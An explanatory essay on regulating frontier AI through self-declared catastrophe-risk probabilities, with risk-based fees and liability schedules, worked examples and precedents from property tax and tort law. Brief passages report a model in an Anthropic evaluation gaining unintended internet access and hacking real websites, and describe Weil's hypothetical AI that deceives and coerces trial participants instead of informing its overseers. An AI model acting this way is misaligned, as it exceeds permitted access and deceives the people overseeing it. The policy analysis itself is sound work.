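# Self-declared AI catastrophe risk with risk-based fees and liability tied to the declaration

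## What would a developer declare, pay and owe?

A self-declared risk scheme is a form of regulation in which a company states how dangerous its own activity is and pays a fee that rises with the risk it declares. The lower the declared risk, the more the company owes if a disaster happens. Developers of frontier AI models, the most capable systems of their day, would declare the risk that one of their models causes a catastrophe or helps someone cause one. No government runs such a scheme. Most parts of the idea come from older work on property taxes, bank supervision and accident law.

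A developer that only had to pay the fee would declare a risk of zero, while one that faced only the liability would declare the highest figure the form allowed. Without the fee, a higher figure would cost it nothing and would reduce what it might owe. The hope is that a regulator can balance the two payments so that a developer's cheapest option is to declare the risk it actually believes.

### Why ask the developer at all

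A regulator could base the fee on something easy to measure instead of on anyone's estimate of the risk. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, recounts that the United States did this for nuclear power. It set each plant's indemnity fee (the payment for federal cover against a very large accident) by multiplying the plant's maximum power output by fixed factors. Such a fee gives an operator a reason to build a smaller plant but not to run it more carefully. A fee based on computing power alone would likewise give a developer no reason to take more care.

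The regulator could also estimate the risk itself. Trout expects this to be costly, and doubts that an agency could learn as much as well-funded developers know. AI developers have a lot of what economists call private information, meaning facts that bear on a deal and that only one side knows. In August 2026 Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, disclosed an internal model, "Model 2", somewhat more capable than the best one it had released. The same document revealed that the filters had been off for eleven months in the lapse The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz observes in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that much of what the company disclosed was voluntary. Outsiders need access to a company to find such things themselves. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assessed the danger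 of AI agents slipping out of control at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says this work required access to the companies' most capable internal models and to nonpublic facts about how staff used them.

However, a developer can declare only what it has noticed. Mowshowitz points to an Anthropic evaluation in which a model had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times and, in three incidents, hacked real websites. The company found out only when trouble at OpenAI prompted it to review its records.

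California's frontier AI law, Senate Bill 53, uses a different method to obtain the same knowledge. Singer and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify* that the law relies on companies, which hold much of the expertise, to disclose their evidence, and gives public bodies the power to check it. Auditors can readily check a claim such as "we ran this test", but they are poorly placed to check a probability because they cannot inspect the belief behind it. Asking for a probability does have a practical advantage, which Trout mentions, in that a developer can reveal what its secrets imply about risk without disclosing the secrets.

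But a developer whose fee depends on the risk it declares has a clear motive to understate that risk, as Trout also says. With a fee alone, many developers would declare low figures, so the scheme also ties liability to the declaration.

### The four parts

The regulator first defines a catastrophe and sets a period, which might be a calendar year. A court must be able to decide afterwards whether a catastrophe happened, so the definition needs a threshold, such as a number of deaths or an amount of damage, and a rule for attributing a disaster to a particular developer. Existing statutes use different thresholds.

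The developer then declares a figure for its own catastrophic risk over that period. In the basic version, this is a declared probability, q. The developer's true probability, p, is the one it really believes, and nobody else can see it.

The developer pays a fee set by the probability it declares, q, whatever happens afterwards. The regulator publishes the fee for every possible declaration in advance, in a fee schedule, F(q). In the simplest case, the fee is proportional to the declared probability, so F(q) = kq, where k is called the fee scale. If k is $10 billion, each declared percentage point adds $100 million to the fee.

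The declaration also fixes the developer's liability, the sum it will owe if the catastrophe occurs. Under the liability schedule, L(q), a lower declared probability means a larger liability, whereas the fee falls with the declaration. The developer owes the sum listed for its declaration, and nobody has to prove that it lied. Nobody could prove that, because a declared 1% chance may have been exactly right even if the catastrophe occurs.

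### One developer, one year

An imaginary developer believes its models have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe next year. A catastrophe here is an incident that does at least $10 billion of damage. The dollar figures that follow are illustrative.

If the developer declares a 1% risk of catastrophe for the year, it pays $100 million in January. If the catastrophe doesn't happen that year, the developer gets no refund and makes a new declaration the next January. If it does happen, the developer owes a further $46.1 billion.

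If the developer instead understates its risk and declares 0.1%, its January bill falls to $10 million. This saves it $90 million compared with an honest declaration if no disaster occurs that year, but if one does, it owes $69.1 billion, which is $23 billion more than if it had declared honestly.

By the developer's own estimate, the lie saves money in ninety-nine years out of a hundred, but it raises the expected cost. The expected cost is the average bill over a very large number of identical years, found by multiplying each possible bill by its chance and adding the results. The lie saves $90 million but adds a 1% chance of owing an extra $23 billion, which has an expected cost of $230 million, so the developer loses $140 million on average. Exaggerating the risk also loses money. Declaring 5% lowers the liability to $30 billion but raises the fee to $500 million, for an expected total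 of $800 million, compared with $561 million for the honest figure.

The same price list has to work for developers with other beliefs, since the regulator does not know what each developer believes. In the liabilities below, each halving of the declared risk adds about $6.9 billion.

| Declared probability | Fee | Owed after a catastrophe | Expected cost if the developer believes 0.1% | Expected cost if it believes 1% | Expected cost if it believes 5% |
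|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $10 million | $69.1 billion | **$79 million** | $701 million | $3,464 million |
| 0.5% | $50 million | $53.0 billion | $103 million | $580 million | $2,699 million |
| 1% | $100 million | $46.1 billion | $146 million | **$561 million** | $2,403 million |
| 2% | $200 million | $39.1 billion | $239 million | $591 million | $2,156 million |
| 5% | $500 million | $30.0 billion | $530 million | $800 million | **$1,998 million** |

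In each of the last three columns, the smallest amount is in the row where the declaration matches the developer's belief. A pair of fee and liability schedules is called a truthful schedule if this holds for every possible belief. A regulator could easily choose schedules that lack this property. If it kept the fee but set a flat liability of $46.1 billion for everyone, a developer's declaration would not affect what it owed after a disaster, and every developer would declare a risk as close to zero as the rules permitted.

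A truthful declaration is one that matches the developer's belief, which may be badly wrong. A developer that sincerely puts the chance at 0.1%, when a better-informed observer would put it at 5%, will declare 0.1%, pay $10 million and be honest. The incentive to be honest is also weak near the developer's true belief. If a developer believes the chance is 1%, declaring 0.5% raises its expected bill by only $19 million. The arithmetic also assumes that the developer cares only about its average bill, gives a debt next year the same weight as a fee today, and can pay what it owes.

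### A probability or a maximum loss

The developer can declare a maximum loss, D, instead of a probability. D is the amount of harm, in money, that the developer says it will not exceed in the period. The fee rises with D, and if the actual harm exceeds D, a liability multiplier, m, raises the damages.

Suppose the fee is two cents per declared dollar and the multiplier is 3. A developer that declares $5 billion pays a fee of $100 million. If its models then do $4 billion of harm, it owes $4 billion because the harm is within its declaration. Had it declared $1 billion, its fee would have been only $20 million, but the same harm would have exceeded its declaration and it would have owed $12 billion.

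The two forms of declaration require different knowledge. A declared probability concerns one event that the regulator has defined, and it doesn't indicate how bad that event would be. With a declared maximum loss, nobody has to define where a lesser accident becomes a catastrophe, but someone has to add up the harm afterwards in dollars, including deaths. A single disaster can't contradict a declared probability of 1%, whereas a loss of $4 billion contradicts a declared maximum of $1 billion, which makes a heavier penalty easier to explain to a judge. However, a declared maximum doesn't show how likely the developer thinks a greater loss is. A developer might declare $5 billion because it thinks anything worse is impossible, or because it thinks anything worse is unlikely enough to risk.

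### What developers publish now

Developers already publish a good deal about their own catastrophic risk, mostly in words. By December 2025, twelve companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, had published frontier safety policies, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Those policies rely on capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a company promises stronger safeguards. A threshold indicates when the company means to act, but not how likely a disaster is. Thresholds can also be vague about when the company will act. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a report card on AI companies, recommends that Google DeepMind make its thresholds "measurable and risk-tiered".

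Anthropic comes closer to a declaration. It expects to issue a risk report every three to six months, in addition to the system card (a document on a model's abilities and hazards) that accompanies each release. According to Mowshowitz, the August 2026 report defines the risk from misalignment, meaning roughly that a model works against what its makers intend, as the total catastrophic harm to expect after safeguards. It splits this into the probability that misalignment occurs, the harm if it does, and the share of that harm that safeguards fail to stop. Multiplying the three gives the expected harm, which is the quantity needed to set a risk-based fee. Mowshowitz accepts the formula but doubts that anyone can measure its inputs.

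Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) grades its main claims in words rather than numbers. It calls unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment "very unlikely" and expected harm from known misalignment "low". Anthropic raised its overall rating for misalignment from "very low" in February to "low" in August, citing greater uncertainty after its models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests. The system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 repeated the change, and the rating was still "low" in November. Mowshowitz tentatively agreed with it, but complained in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) that such judgments are in the end "a function of vibes".

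If "very low" meant 0.1% and "low" meant 1%, the move from one to the other would have raised the fee in the example above from $10 million to $100 million. But nothing ties the words to those percentages, and a reader could defend figures ten times higher or lower.

Outside reviewers have also found risk claims poorly supported or hard to check. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the February report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from AI automating research was very low. METR had access to private data when it reviewed the August edition in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes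 settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on the company's own report, and Anthropic had a right to veto the review, though it made no redactions. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that AI companies' claims about losing control of their systems are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove.

People have already estimated AI catastrophe risk, though they would not have to pay based on their estimates. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, gave a 10% chance that AI could kill all humans within ten years and called current risks low, as Maxwell (2026) reported in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*. That was one employee's view of AI in general, not a company's estimate for its own models over the next year. *Prioritizing risks from AI* surveyed 272 experts about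 the chance of a catastrophe within five years, defined as more than a million deaths, over $100 billion in financial losses, or intangible damage on the scale of a civilisation. Assuming business as usual, they judged the chance to be above 10% for 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk. These examples show that people can answer the kind of question the scheme requires. It is harder to say whether their answers are any good, and the experts rated whole categories of risk rather than any single developer's share.

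### Disasters that leave nobody to pay

The scheme can work only for harms that leave courts functioning and the developer able to pay. Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof when it owes more than anyone can collect from it. Trout describes an "extreme judgment-proof problem" for the worst AI disasters, in which insurers and even the government might also be unable to pay.

The problem arises even in catastrophes far less severe than extinction. Suppose the developer that believes its risk is 1% has $40 billion in collectible assets, the most anyone could take from it after a disaster. On the price list above, every declaration below about 1.8% carries a liability larger than that. The developer would therefore lose all $40 billion after a catastrophe whether it had declared 1% or 0.1%, but declaring 0.1% would save it $90 million in fees.

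No amount of liability would matter in the catastrophe Hubinger described. For such cases, Trout proposes that the government take over the liability in exchange for a fee that developers pay in advance. The fee would depend on the risk, as estimated by a survey of experts that includes developers.

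## Where does pricing people at their own word come from?

The oldest forms of the idea concern property. A tax on houses or cargo needs a value for each item. The owner knows that value best, but pays less tax by understating it. Under a Harberger tax, named after the economist Arnold Harberger, the owner states the value and pays tax on it, but must sell to anyone who offers that price. The duty to sell gives the owner a reason not to state a low value just to reduce the tax.

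### A house with a price on it

Suppose a house is worth $300,000 to its owner. Each year there is a one in ten chance that a serious buyer comes along, and the most that buyer would pay could be anything from $200,000 to $400,000, with every figure equally likely. At a stated price of $300,000, half of such buyers would take the house, so the chance of a sale is 5% a year. Let the tax rate also be 5%. (The figures are illustrative.)

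If the owner of a $300,000 house states $250,000, they save $2,500 a year in tax. But three-quarters of buyers would pay that price, so the chance of a sale rises to 7.5%, and a sale would lose the owner $50,000. That risk costs $3,750 a year on average, which leaves the owner $1,250 worse off than if they had stated $300,000. Stating $350,000 adds $2,500 to the tax and brings a 2.5% chance of a $50,000 profit, worth $1,250 on average, so the owner is again $1,250 worse off.

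The owner does best by stating the honest price here only because the tax rate equals the chance that someone buys at that price. With the same buyers, the owner's best price to state would be $330,000 under a 2% tax and $250,000 under a 10% tax.

To see why, let v be what the house is worth to the owner, s the stated price, t the tax rate and c(s) the chance that someone buys at s. The owner's expected gain is c(s)(s − v) − ts. Raising the price by a dollar costs t in tax and brings in an average of c(s), since the owner gets the extra dollar only if the house sells. The higher price also makes a sale slightly less likely, but at s = v this loses the owner nothing, because selling at v brings no profit. The honest price is therefore best when t = c(v). A tax authority would have to know how often each kind of property would find a buyer, and a single rate can't make honest pricing best for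 both a plain warehouse and an odd cottage.

### From ships to everything people own

Denmark used a version of this for the Sound Dues, its toll on ships passing between the North Sea and the Baltic. The toll was 1–2% of the cargo's declared value, and the Crown could buy the cargo at that value. At the 1% rate, a captain who declared half the value of a cargo worth 10,000 daler saved 50 daler but lost 5,000 if the Crown bought it. The Crown had to buy only one such cargo in a hundred to cancel the gain. It had no reason to buy cargo at full price, so an honest captain had little to fear.

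In 1905 the Chinese revolutionary Sun Yat-sen proposed the same bargain for land. Each landowner would declare the land's value and pay an annual tax on it, and the state could always buy the land at that price. *An analysis of Dr. Sun Yat-sen's self-assessment scheme for land taxation* (Niou and Tan, 1994) later examined the plan. Harberger's version, in a 1965 paper on tax reform in Latin America, let any bidder force a sale, so the threat of a sale no longer depended on officials having the money and the will to buy.

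The legal scholar Saul Levmore revived the idea in 1982. Bell and Parchomovsky (2005), in *Bargaining for Takings Compensation*, recount that Levmore started from income tax, where people report their own earnings and large enough penalties curb underreporting. For property tax, the penalty would be a forced sale at the reported value, to the government or another buyer.

Posner and Weyl had a different aim in *Property Is Only Another Name for Monopoly* (2017). They argue that an ordinary owner behaves like a monopolist and asks roughly what the likely buyer would pay, so some people who value the property more than its owner don't get it. In the example above, an untaxed owner would ask $350,000 and turn away everyone willing to pay between $300,000 and $350,000. A tax on the stated price brings that price down. Posner and Weyl would apply such a tax to far more than land. Fennell (2019),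 in *Property Attachments*, describes such a system as putting everyone's belongings "perpetually on the block" and calls it an unusually bold challenge to traditional ownership.

### What owners declared in Taiwan and Bogotá

Taiwan had a law close to these proposals from 1954 to 1977. Landowners declared the value of their land, which set both their tax and their compensation if the state took it. Chang (2012), in *Self-Assessment of Takings Compensation*, found that most owners declared less than the market value. Chang considers this rational, mainly because the chance of the state taking a given plot was much lower than the tax rate. If the tax were 1% and the yearly chance of a taking 0.1%, every $1,000 an owner left off the declaration would save $10 in tax and cost $1 in compensation on average.

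Raising the chance of a taking to match the tax rate would not have been enough to make owners state the true value. Unlike a bargain hunter, a government that needs land for a road buys whatever is in the way, even if the price is not low. If the stated value has no effect on the chance of a purchase, an owner gains by stating the lowest possible value when that chance is below the tax rate and the highest possible value when it is above. When the two are equal, every stated value costs the owner the same on average, so the owner has no financial reason to prefer the true one.

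Colombia's *Ley 44 de 1990* let property tax be based on the owner's own valuation instead of the official one. Bogotá adopted self-assessment in 1994, when official valuations were badly out of date and, for 40% of properties, only 10–20% of the market price. The city relied on fines and minimum values. Owners could not declare less than the official valuation or half the market value, and in later years they also could not declare less than the previous year's figure plus inflation.

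Revenue rose by 117% in one year, before adjusting for inflation, and the number of properties in the system grew from about 450,000 to 930,527. The OECD's *Strengthening tax morale in Bogotá* calls the reform a landmark. But the values owners declared stayed well below market prices. The city had no reliable data on those prices and opened no cases over understated values in 1994.

The legal minimums influenced the values owners stated more than the owners' honesty did. After a court struck down the half-of-market-value rule in 1995, owners generally took their earlier figure and added inflation. Congress abolished the previous-year minimum in 2000, after falling property prices had left many owners with stated values above what their homes would sell for. The share of taxpayers who stated more than the official valuation fell from 27% in 2001 to 16% in 2002.

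So Bogotá's owners were fairly willing to report that a property existed, which the city could check, but much less willing to report what it was worth. An AI regulator could copy Bogotá's minimum values and refuse any declaration below, say, 0.5%. But to choose that number, it would have to estimate the risk itself, which self-declaration was meant to make unnecessary.

### Accidents and compulsory purchase

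Levmore also applied self-assessment to tort law, which makes people pay for harm they cause. After an accident, a court has to put a price on the loss, and the victim gains by exaggerating it. A value the victim stated beforehand and paid tax on is harder to inflate.

Under one later variant, people would state what each kind of injury would cost them and pay a yearly tax in proportion to those sums and to how often such injuries happen. Anyone who injured them would owe the stated sum. This is close to buying insurance, and it has the same weakness as a land law under which the chance of a purchase is fixed. If the chance of an injury is one in a thousand and the tax is a tenth of a cent on the dollar, each extra $1 million of stated loss adds $1,000 to the tax and an average of $1,000 to the compensation. People would have a reason to state their true loss only if they wanted full cover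 and no more.

Bell and Parchomovsky applied self-assessment to compulsory purchase, where the danger is that owners will overstate what their property is worth. When the government announces that it wants a property, the owner names a price, and the government must either pay it or leave the property alone. If the government declines, the owner pays extra tax on the higher value. An owner who then sells for less than the stated price within seventy years must also hand over the difference. In their example, an owner whose price of $300,000 was declined later sells for $210,000 and owes the city $90,000. The extra tax goes to a charity of the owner's choice, because a city that kept it could raise money by announcing projects it never meant to build.

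Bell and Parchomovsky concede that their penalties do not exactly match what an owner could gain by exaggerating, so owners would still base the figure they declare partly on guesses about what the government was willing to pay.

### Objections

The legal scholar Richard Epstein is sceptical of self-valuation schemes in general. In *The Use and Limits of Self-Valuation Systems* (2014), Epstein writes that they "must bite both ways", because penalising undervaluation does no good if owners can overvalue without penalty, and vice versa. The schemes must also restrain whoever forces the sale, and Epstein considers this much harder than restraining the owner alone. Epstein adds that nobody has moved to try them in any active property market, despite decades of academic interest and plenty of discontent with the existing rules.

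Taiwan's 23 years are a fair reply to that last point, but its law failed in just the way Epstein's main argument implies. The tax penalised owners every year for declaring high values, while the penalty for declaring low ones was too unlikely to matter. Bell and Parchomovsky's extra tax and limit on resale are meant to deter low declarations in compulsory purchase. In laboratory experiments, DeSantis, McCarter and Winn found that two tax-based alternatives to compulsory purchase, one of which they call revealed assessment taxation, helped buyers assemble the land a project needed. That result concerns completing deals and does not settle whether owners would declare honest values year after year.

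Another objection is that owners would change what they own to avoid a sale. *Should we move to self-assessed property taxation?* (2017), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, points out that people's plans and skills fit the particular things they own, and that they can't sell those plans along with the house. Posner and Weyl would let owners set one price for a bundle of belongings, but an owner could then put together a bundle that suits nobody else and safely state a low value for it. The tax would raise too little, and people would arrange their lives around avoiding it.

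An AI developer could use the same trick by choosing a corporate form that is hard to sue. It might put its riskiest model in a subsidiary with few assets. The subsidiary could declare a tiny risk at little cost because it could never pay the larger liability.

### When the declaration is a risk

Nobody can buy a developer's 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, so a self-declared risk scheme has to replace the forced sale with a larger liability for developers that declare a low risk. This is clumsier than a forced sale, partly because a low price attracts buyers, whereas a low declaration does not make a catastrophe more likely. A developer that believes its risk is 1% faces a 1% chance of liability whatever it declares, much as a Taiwanese landowner faced the same chance of a new road whatever value they declared.

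The liability therefore has to fall steeply at low declarations and more gently at high ones, as it does in the price list for the imaginary developer. Suppose instead that it fell at a constant rate, with each extra percentage point declared adding $100 million to the fee and taking $10 billion off the liability. A developer that believed its risk was 0.9% would save an expected $90 million in liability per point, less than the fee, so it would declare zero. One that believed its risk was 1.1% would save an expected $110 million per point, so it would declare the highest figure allowed.

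Liability also rarely takes effect. The house in the example would sell about once in twenty years at an honest price. A developer with a true probability of 1% a year has a 90% chance of going ten years without a catastrophe, and one with a true probability of 0.1% has a 99% chance. After ten years without a catastrophe, a regulator would have very little evidence about which of the two it was dealing with, and the developer's managers would have no experience of what a false declaration costs.

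Liability also comes due only after a disaster, which may already have left the company unable to pay. A forced sale works even if the owner is insolvent, because the buyer provides the money and the house is already there to transfer.

Chang's explanation for Taiwan also applies to AI developers. The imaginary developer that declared 0.1% instead of 1% saved $90 million in fees but added $230 million in expected liability. If it expected to avoid paying the added liability in more than about 61% of catastrophes, the false declaration would be cheaper.

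### Trout's indemnity programme

Several proposals for AI address this weakness by acting before a catastrophe happens. Trout would have developers pay for government cover with each training run, and would make the programme compulsory above a threshold of "effective compute", meaning computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms. A government agency would estimate how bad various disasters would be. The fee would be based on a survey, perhaps yearly, with questions such as how likely a given disaster is from a model trained on a given amount of compute. Developers would have to take part in the latest survey before training a new frontier model.

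Trout uses the Bayesian Truth Serum, which Drazen Prelec published in 2004, to get honest answers. Each respondent answers a question and also predicts how the others will answer. The method rewards respondents whose answers are more common than people predicted. Suppose respondents predict, on average, that 20% of the group will put the chance of a disaster above 1%, but 30% do. Those who gave that answer earn a bonus.

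The bonus encourages honesty because people tend to treat their own view as a clue to what others think. Someone who privately considers the risk high will expect that opinion to be more common than the rest of the group predicts, and so will expect the honest answer to earn the bonus. This holds only if respondents have no stronger reason to lie and believe that a large enough majority of the others are also answering honestly.

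A developer has a stronger reason to give low estimates, because they would reduce its own fee. Trout offers two remedies. One is to make the survey rewards larger than the saving on the fee. The other is to ignore a developer's answers when calculating its own fee, so that they affect only what its competitors pay. Developers could still agree to give low estimates, but each would be tempted to break the agreement to raise its rivals' fees. The vast majority of respondents would also be independent experts, collusion would carry heavy fines, and whistleblowers would receive modest rewards.

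Ignoring a developer's answers about itself removes the temptation to understate its risk. But it also leaves out the respondent that knows most about the model, and gives weight to the answers of competitors that would like the fee to be high. Paying very large rewards keeps the developer's knowledge in the calculation, but the rewards would have to be large enough to compete with fees that could reach hundreds of millions of dollars. Trout acknowledges that the Truth Serum needs more testing, although the studies so far agree with the theory.

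The method's great advantage is that it can reward an answer immediately, without waiting for a disaster, so it can be used even for extinction. But it rewards honest opinions, and experts who share a blind spot would honestly give wrong answers. The programme has the risk-based fee of a self-declared risk scheme but doesn't tie liability to the declaration. A developer that gave a low estimate would owe nothing extra after a catastrophe, because the government would have taken over the debt.

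### Weil's punitive damages

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil would keep liability but apply it to smaller accidents. In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It has trouble recruiting patients and, instead of telling its overseers, deceives and coerces people into taking part. Some fall ill and sue. The same misalignment in a more capable or more patient system might have caused much greater harm, so the court would add punitive damages for the catastrophe the developer risked but happened to avoid.

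If training and deploying the system had created a one in a million chance of human extinction, the punitive damages would total a millionth of the value of avoiding extinction, divided among the related lawsuits. Each plaintiff's share would be N × (CP/CT) × (EP/EA). N is the expected harm too large for anyone to compensate, and CP/CT is the plaintiff's part of the total expected harm that courts can compensate. EP measures how much precautions against this plaintiff's injury also reduce the catastrophic risk, and EA is the same measure for the average injury. If precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the catastrophic risk, EP is 1, and if they cut the catastrophic risk by only 10%, EP is 0.2. A developer that prevented small, embarrassing accidents without making a catastrophe less likely would generally not reduce its punitive damages.

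American regulators commonly value a life on the order of $10 million. At that value, a one in a million chance of killing all eight billion people is an expected loss of $80 billion. That is twice the imaginary developer's $40 billion in collectible assets, so the judgment-proof problem can return even when the accident was small.

Trout has other doubts about the plan. This use of punitive damages would be unprecedented and might violate the constitutional guarantee of due process. Suitable small accidents may be hard to find, and courts' estimates of the link between a small harm and a catastrophe would vary widely. Developers might decide that their money is better spent on good lawyers than on safety. Weil accepts that the quantities are hard to estimate and suggests using tests of what a model can do and how likely it is to do it.

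Under this plan, a jury decides what risk a reasonable person with the developer's information would have estimated when the developer trained or deployed the model. If N came from the developer's own declaration instead, declaring a higher risk would raise both the damages and the fee, and both would push developers to declare low.

### Bonds with triggers that the developer writes

A proposal for AI risk bonds leaves more of the terms to the developer. The developer borrows money from investors, puts it in escrow, and defines in advance the kind of harmful event and the threshold that would trigger a payout. If such an event occurs, some or all of the money goes to the victims. Otherwise the investors get it back with interest. The proposal lets the developer define the event on the grounds that no outsider can list every way an AI system might misbehave. Accredited auditors would supply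 standard measurements of the system, and investors would demand more interest from a developer whose system looked dangerous or whose definition was vague.

Escrow is a good way to make sure money can be collected from a bankrupt company, and the interest rate resembles a risk-based fee set by a market instead of a regulator. The proposal covers failures of present-day systems, such as persistent false statements, but not existential risk.

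Investors probably would not punish a trigger that is too narrow, though the bond's supporters also expect them to. Investors lose their money when the trigger is met, so a narrow trigger makes the bond safer for them, and they should accept less interest. Victims of any harm outside the trigger's definition would bear the losses. Because the payout comes from the investors' money, a developer that made its system sound safe would borrow more cheaply and owe nothing extra under the bond if the system then caused a disaster.

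## Which fee and liability make an honest probability the cheapest?

A developer that believes the chance of a catastrophe is p, and declares q, pays a fee F(q) and, if the catastrophe happens, a liability L(q). Its expected cost is F(q) + pL(q). The regulator needs to choose F and L so that q = p is the cheapest declaration for every p.

The derivation below assumes a risk-neutral developer, meaning it cares only about its expected cost. A developer that also dislikes uncertainty may declare a different probability, as Liu and Saona (2026) show in *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* for one of the payment rules described below. All dollar amounts are calculated from invented figures.

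### The price of a dollar of relief

When a developer raises its declaration slightly, its fee rises at the rate F′(q) and its liability changes at the rate L′(q), which is negative. The move is worth making as long as the extra fee is smaller than p times the liability it removes. At the cheapest declaration the two are equal, so F′(q) + pL′(q) = 0. For honesty to be cheapest, this has to hold at q = p, and it has to hold for every p:

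F′(p) + pL′(p) = 0.

A developer that declares a higher probability is in effect buying relief from part of its liability with a larger fee. The price of a dollar of relief is the extra fee divided by the liability removed, and the condition requires that price to equal the declared probability. Relief must cost one cent per dollar at a declaration of 1% and five cents at a declaration of 5%. A dollar of relief is worth p dollars to a developer that believes the probability is p, so it keeps buying until the price reaches p, which happens when it declares p.

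The imaginary developer's price list has this property. Raising the declared probability from 1% to 1.01% adds $1 million to the fee and cuts the liability by about $100 million, so each dollar of liability removed costs about one cent in fees. Raising it from 5% to 5.01% also adds $1 million to the fee but cuts the liability by only about $20 million, so each dollar removed costs about five cents.

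A zero slope can mark the most expensive declaration as well as the cheapest, so the slope on either side of p matters too. If the zero-slope condition holds at every probability, then F′(q) = −qL′(q), and the slope of the expected cost is (p − q)L′(q). As long as liability falls when the declaration rises, that slope is negative below p and positive above it, so the honest figure is cheaper than every other figure. A regulator that gave a discount for high declarations and charged more for them after a disaster could satisfy the same equation and make honesty the most expensive choice.

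A fee that pushes declarations down and a liability that pushes them up are therefore not enough to make developers honest. The next two schedules have both pressures, but neither leads developers to declare their true probability.

### Two schedules that fail

The simplest pair is linear, with F(q) = kq and L(q) = L0 − bq, where L0 is the liability at a declaration of zero and b is the rate at which it falls. The expected cost is pL0 + (k − pb)q, a straight line in q, so the cheapest declaration is always at one end. A developer declares zero if p is below k/b and the highest figure allowed if p is above it. Changing k or b only moves this threshold. In the earlier example, liability also fell at a constant rate, so each dollar of relief cost one cent at every declaration and developers went to one extreme or the other.

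A regulator might next try a liability inversely proportional to the declaration, L(q) = c/q. This sounds fair, since a developer that declares half the risk owes twice as much. But the expected cost, kq + pc/q, is lowest at

q = √(pc/k).

Suppose k is $10 billion and c is $100 million, so c/k is 1%. A developer with a true probability of 0.01% then declares 0.1%. This lowers its expected cost from $101 million to $20 million, because an honest declaration would make it owe $1 trillion after a catastrophe. A developer with a true probability of 4% declares 2%, which lowers its expected cost from $500 million to $400 million. Only a developer whose true probability is exactly 1% declares it honestly.

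These errors would mislead a regulator that believed the declarations. One developer is 400 times as dangerous as the other, but the probability it declares is only 20 times as high.

The errors are predictable, so a regulator that knew how developers respond could recover the honest probability by squaring each declaration and dividing by 1%. It could also change which terms go with each declaration. A developer whose honest probability is 0.01% declares 0.1% to get a $10 million fee and a $100 billion liability, so the regulator could list those terms next to "0.01%" instead. If it relabelled every row this way, the fee would be $1 billion × √q and the liability $1 billion ÷ √q, which satisfy the condition. In general, if people respond to a set of rules in a predictable way, some other set of rules leads to the same payments with everyone telling the truth. Economists call this the revelation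 principle.

The relabelling also shows that the developer doesn't need to state a probability. *Dual Scoring* notes that, for beliefs in general, an experimenter can ask someone to choose from a set instead of asking for a number. A developer whose lawyers would not let it write down "1%" could pick a contract from a list, and the regulator could work out the probability from its choice.

The table shows the price of removing one more dollar of liability. Each developer chooses the declaration where that price reaches its true probability of catastrophe.

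| Declared probability | Linear pair | Inverse pair | Any truthful schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 cent | 0.01 cents | 0.1 cents |
| 1% | 1 cent | 1 cent | 1 cent |
| 2% | 1 cent | 4 cents | 2 cents |
| 4% | 1 cent | 16 cents | 4 cents |

### A proportional fee that works

If the regulator wants to keep the proportional fee, kq, the condition leaves it almost no choice about the liability. The fee has a constant slope of k, so the liability must have a slope of −k/q, and the only curves with that slope are

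L(q) = L0 + k ln(1/q),

where ln is the natural logarithm. The imaginary developer's price list came from this formula, with k = $10 billion and L0 = 0, which is why the honest figure was the cheapest in every column.

Declaring q instead of p costs the developer an extra k[q − p + p ln(p/q)] on average. At any level of risk, this extra cost is about 1.4 times the honest fee for a tenfold understatement and about a fifth of it for a twofold understatement.

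The constant L0 does not affect honesty, because it adds the same amount to what every developer owes after a catastrophe. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, state that a payment rule that rewards honest forecasts still does so after adding a term that depends only on what happened. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) writes the logarithmic rule with a separate free constant for each outcome. A regulator can therefore set L0 to the ordinary compensation that a court would award for the harm. The developer would owe the victims their actual losses plus k ln(1/q), and its cheapest declaration would stay the same, provided that the declaration did not affect the size of the losses.

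The formula gives an infinite liability at a declaration of zero, so the regulator would have to set a minimum declaration or treat zero as a promise of unlimited liability. Above zero, the liability rises slowly as the declared probability falls. A developer that declared one in a million would be liable for $138 billion, and one that declared one in a billion would be liable for $207 billion. Under the inverse schedule, the liability for declaring one in a million would be $100 trillion.

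### A curved fee that works

The regulator can also let the liability fall at a constant rate and bend the fee instead:

F(q) = kq²/2 and L(q) = L0 − kq.

At a declaration of q, the fee has slope kq and the liability has slope −k, so each dollar of relief from liability again costs q dollars in fees. The liability is the same straight line that failed in the linear pair. This pair makes an honest declaration the cheapest because the fee is curved.

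The fee scale k has to be much larger in this pair. With k at $10 billion, a developer that believed the risk was 1% but declared 0.1% would pay only $405,000 more on average than if it had declared honestly. With k at $1 trillion and L0 at $50 billion, a developer that honestly declares 1% pays a $50 million fee and faces a $40 billion liability, for an expected cost of $450 million. Declaring 0.1% instead would raise that to $490.5 million, and declaring 5% would raise it to $1.25 billion.

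A large advantage of this pair is that nobody can owe more than L0. If the regulator set L0 at $40 billion, the imaginary developer could pay its liability in full even after declaring a probability close to zero, though declarations could then not exceed 4%, where the liability reaches zero. On the logarithmic price list, the same developer cannot pay the full liability for any declaration below about 1.8%.

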